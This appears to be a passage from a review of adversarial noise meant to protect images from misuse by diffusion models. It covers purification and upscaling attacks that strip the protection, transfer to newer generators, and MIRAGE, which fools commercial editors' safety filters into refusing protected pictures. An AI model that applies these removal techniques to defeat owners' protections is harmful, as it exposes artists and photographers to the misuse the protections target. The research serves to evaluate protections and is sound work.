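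If the picture is later compressed at a higher quality, most of the changes survive because the rounding is finer than they are. At a much lower quality, they can still disappear. Bala and colleagues tested a version that alters only brightness at qualities from 65 to 95, and at every quality it changed the edits more than the older methods did. Without compression, *DCT-Shield* protected about as well as PhotoGuard, with average human ratings of 4.35 and 4.16 respectively. Its noise was slightly larger, typically 10.6 levels compared with 9.8, but people rated it less visible.

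### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to misuse a picture and suspects it contains protective noise can use a diffusion model to purify it. DiffPure, a method developed for classifiers, adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then has the model remove both. Adding too little noise leaves some of the protection, and adding too much changes the picture. GrIDPure, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, instead makes many small corrections on overlapping parts of the picture and blends each result with the previous version.

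On faces with AdvDM's noise, DiffPure and GrIDPure both brought the FID back to about 120, the level for clean photographs. GrIDPure's output was closer to the original picture, with a typical difference of 7.5 levels, compared with 20 for DiffPure. GrIDPure works less well on oil paintings, where it can remove the paint's texture along with the noise.

Zhao and colleagues also computed noise with DiffPure included in the optimisation, as someone protecting an image might do if they expected purification. This raised the FID after purification only from 118 to 133. It also made the noise weaker when the images were not purified, lowering the FID from 425 to 282.

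Hönig, Rando and colleagues used human judges in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* because FID is a poor measure of whether a picture captures an artist's style. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, and protected 18 pictures by each with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these pictures, both before and after applying each of four removal methods, and generated pictures from ten prompts. For each prompt, five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the result with one from a model trained on unprotected art, judging style and quality separately. A removal method that worked perfectly would win 50% of these comparisons, and perfect protection would keep it near 0%.

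The most effective method was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to the picture and then redraws it with an upscaling model trained on noisy images. Its median success rate was above 40% for all three tools. Glaze failed fairly often even when no one tried to remove its noise. Images from a model trained with a standard script won 30% of comparisons against the unprotected baseline, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the training setup.

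Glaze's developers had argued that an earlier purification method worked poorly for artists whom the generator did not already know. Noisy upscaling worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), but the sample had only ten artists and results varied widely between them. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. If the harm is lost sales, however, buyers' opinions may matter more than experts'.

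Park and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. After noisy upscaling, face scores for the six methods they tested, including PDM, were between 0.404 and 0.413, about the same as the unprotected score of 0.408. General image models can also remove protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted such models to denoise pictures with six kinds of protection, and did better than specialised removal methods across eight case studies. Park and colleagues repeated this test with FLUX, an open image model, and PDM's face score rose to 0.373, just below the unprotected score of 0.389.

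Unlike these methods, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) depends on how the protector made the noise. Anyone can download the protection tools, so *LightShed* used them to make protected examples and trained a model to recognise and remove the noise. The model detected 99.98% of pictures that Nightshade had altered and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Removing the noise harms the artist because it makes the pictures usable again. Detection alone need not, since a company that discarded the flagged pictures would leave the work out of its training data.

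### Other training settings and other models

Protection can also fail without any processing. Zhao and colleagues found that it depends heavily on whether the misuser trains the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns prompts into numbers. The protector can't control this choice. Anti-DreamBooth raised the FID from 96 to 408 when DreamBooth training included the text encoder, but only from 149 to 215 when it didn't.

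Tang and colleagues found that edits of protected photographs often matched the prompt better than edits of clean ones, and the effect was stronger when the prompt asked for a change of style. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit photographs protected with PhotoGuard's noise into styles such as Cubism. In 78% of cases, the edit matched the style at least as well as the edit of the clean photograph did, by a CLIP-based score. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The score may rise partly because the edit keeps less of the photograph, which someone misusing the photograph might not want.

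A different generator is a harder test of whether the noise survives. Park and colleagues computed noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned newer versions on the protected faces. Stable Diffusion XL differs from 1.5 in its encoder, text encoders and denoising network.

| Protection | Face score, 1.5 | Face score, 2.1 | Face score, XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
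| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

All three methods transferred well to version 2.1. On XL, only PDM still had an effect, and it was much smaller. PhotoGuard's encoder attack also had almost no effect on the success of edits by newer transformer editors, even when Abdel Magid and colleagues computed it on those editors.

Commercial services are even harder to protect against because the protector has no access to their weights. *EditShield* (2023), an encoder attack against instruction-based editors, reported limited protection on online platforms. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Nasery, Kumar and colleagues computed four kinds of noise on an open FLUX model with a budget of 16/255 and sent the protected pictures to GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok. An AI judge counted between 2% and 14% of the edits as failures. Some of those edits would probably have failed without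 the noise too.

### Triggering a service's own filter

*MIRAGE* aims at the filters that commercial services use to block prohibited content. If the filter mistakes a harmless photograph for a prohibited one, the service refuses to edit it, whatever the prompt. The protector cannot see the filter, so the method computes gradients on eight public models, most of them similar to CLIP:

maximise the sum over models Fₖ of the average over targets y of cos(Fₖ(x + δ), Fₖ(y)), subject to the noise budget.

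The targets are a few pictures and phrases that stand for prohibited content. PGD runs for 5,000 signed steps, or about 15 minutes for a 1024 × 1024 picture. Each gradient uses the whole picture at reduced size and small patches at full size. Without the patches, Grok's refusal rate at a budget of 8/255 fell from 75% to 17%.

GPT-Image refused 100% of the 148 pictures with a noise budget of 16/255, Grok refused 94% and Gemini refused 88.5%. The next table covers a subset of 48 pictures of people.

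| Budget and processing | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| 8/255 | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255, then JPEG, blur or shrinking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255, then purification by a diffusion model | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| 16/255, then noise computed to undo the effect | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

These results are far better than those of the older methods against the same services. JPEG compression, blurring and shrinking did not weaken them, but a square crop like those in social media previews, combined with extra contrast and sharpening, reduced refusals to between 73% and 77%. Transfer is probably easier here because the filters all do a similar classification task, while the generators differ more. Companies also have reason to accept some false alarms, since harmful output is worse for them than a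 refused edit.

The protection lasts only as long as the filters keep making this mistake. Grok's refusals changed considerably between early and mid-June 2026, apparently because of an unannounced update. An editor running on the misuser's own computer has no such filter, although Nasery and colleagues had some success in adding a PhotoGuard-style loss for one local model. The tests cover only editing services, and a social network's filter might also block the owner from posting the picture.

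### Whether weak protection is worth having

Hönig and colleagues argue that such protection cannot become reliable, because the protector has to act first. Once someone has downloaded a picture, its noise is fixed, and anyone who wants to misuse it can wait for better removal tools. The removal methods Hönig and colleagues used relied on techniques that existed before the protections came out. New versions of Glaze and Mist appeared after the user study and failed against the same methods. Glaze 2.1 then targeted those methods, but it cannot help pictures that are already online. Hönig and colleagues worry most about artists who publish work because they think it is safe. In an article from the University of Cambridge, Foerster likewise says that artists need to know they are still at risk.

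The opposing view is that protection only has to make misuse harder. Salman and colleagues state this aim in the title of their PhotoGuard paper, and Nasery and colleagues share it. Many people who misuse images will not run a purifier. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who co-wrote the LightShed paper, sees the attack as an opportunity to develop better protection with artists, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

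The argument that protective noise makes misuse take more effort is sound in principle but weak for most existing tools. JPEG compression by a website takes no effort from the misuser, and it removed most of the effect of the older methods in Park and colleagues' tests. Purification is also quick. GrIDPure takes about two minutes per picture on one graphics card, while Glaze takes about ten to protect one, according to Zhao and colleagues. The argument is stronger for PDM, *GAP-Diff* and *MIRAGE*, whose noise mostly survives ordinary handling, so a misuser has to make at least some effort to remove it.

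Whether adding noise leaves the owner better off also depends heavily on what they would do without it. An owner who has to publish a portfolio anyway loses only some picture quality and computing time, but one who publishes a private photograph because they trust the noise would have been better off without it.

### Support from model developers

Salman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers of image generators offer a tool for protecting pictures against their current model, and train later models to respond to the same noise. The noise would then work as a deliberate trigger, so owners would not have to hope that it transfers to newer models.

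Companies that run their models as a service can keep such a response in place, but anyone can modify a model with open weights. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) sets four requirements for open models: they should disrupt the misuse of protected pictures, treat other pictures normally, support existing protection tools, and keep their response when someone tries to train it away.

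In one test, Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder and part of its decoder were trained to turn pictures protected with Mist noise, at a budget of only 2/255, into high-contrast patterns and to leave clean pictures alone. To remove this response, an attacker makes protected versions of some clean pictures and trains the encoder to reconstruct the clean ones from them.

Kang and colleagues prepare for this by simulating the attack during their own training and rewarding the model for still responding afterwards. This is a two-level problem like Anti-DreamBooth's. Simulating a whole attack at every update would take too much computation, so they run one longer attack per pass through the data, record how far it moves the weights, and start the short simulations from there.

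The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, so a higher value means stronger protection. The last column, converted from the reported PSNR, gives the typical difference per pixel value between the model's output and the original model's output when each encodes and decodes a clean picture.

| Model | Before the attack | After 20 passes of the attack | Error on clean pictures, in levels |
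|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | – | – |
| Trained to respond | 0.751 | 0.118 | 7.3 |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 8.2 |
| With longer simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 13.2 |

Noise that is very hard to see had more than three times the effect once the model was trained to respond to it. No improvement to the noise alone has matched that gain at the same budget. Without the longer simulations, one pass of the attack removed the response. The longer simulations preserved it but almost doubled the error on clean pictures, which affects everyone who uses the model. A second run kept less of the effect, at 0.495. Some of the measured distance comes from edits that have degraded into texture.

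The test also assumes that the misuser cannot obtain the original encoder and decoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder and decoder are public, so the approach could protect pictures only from models that developers release with the response built in. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".
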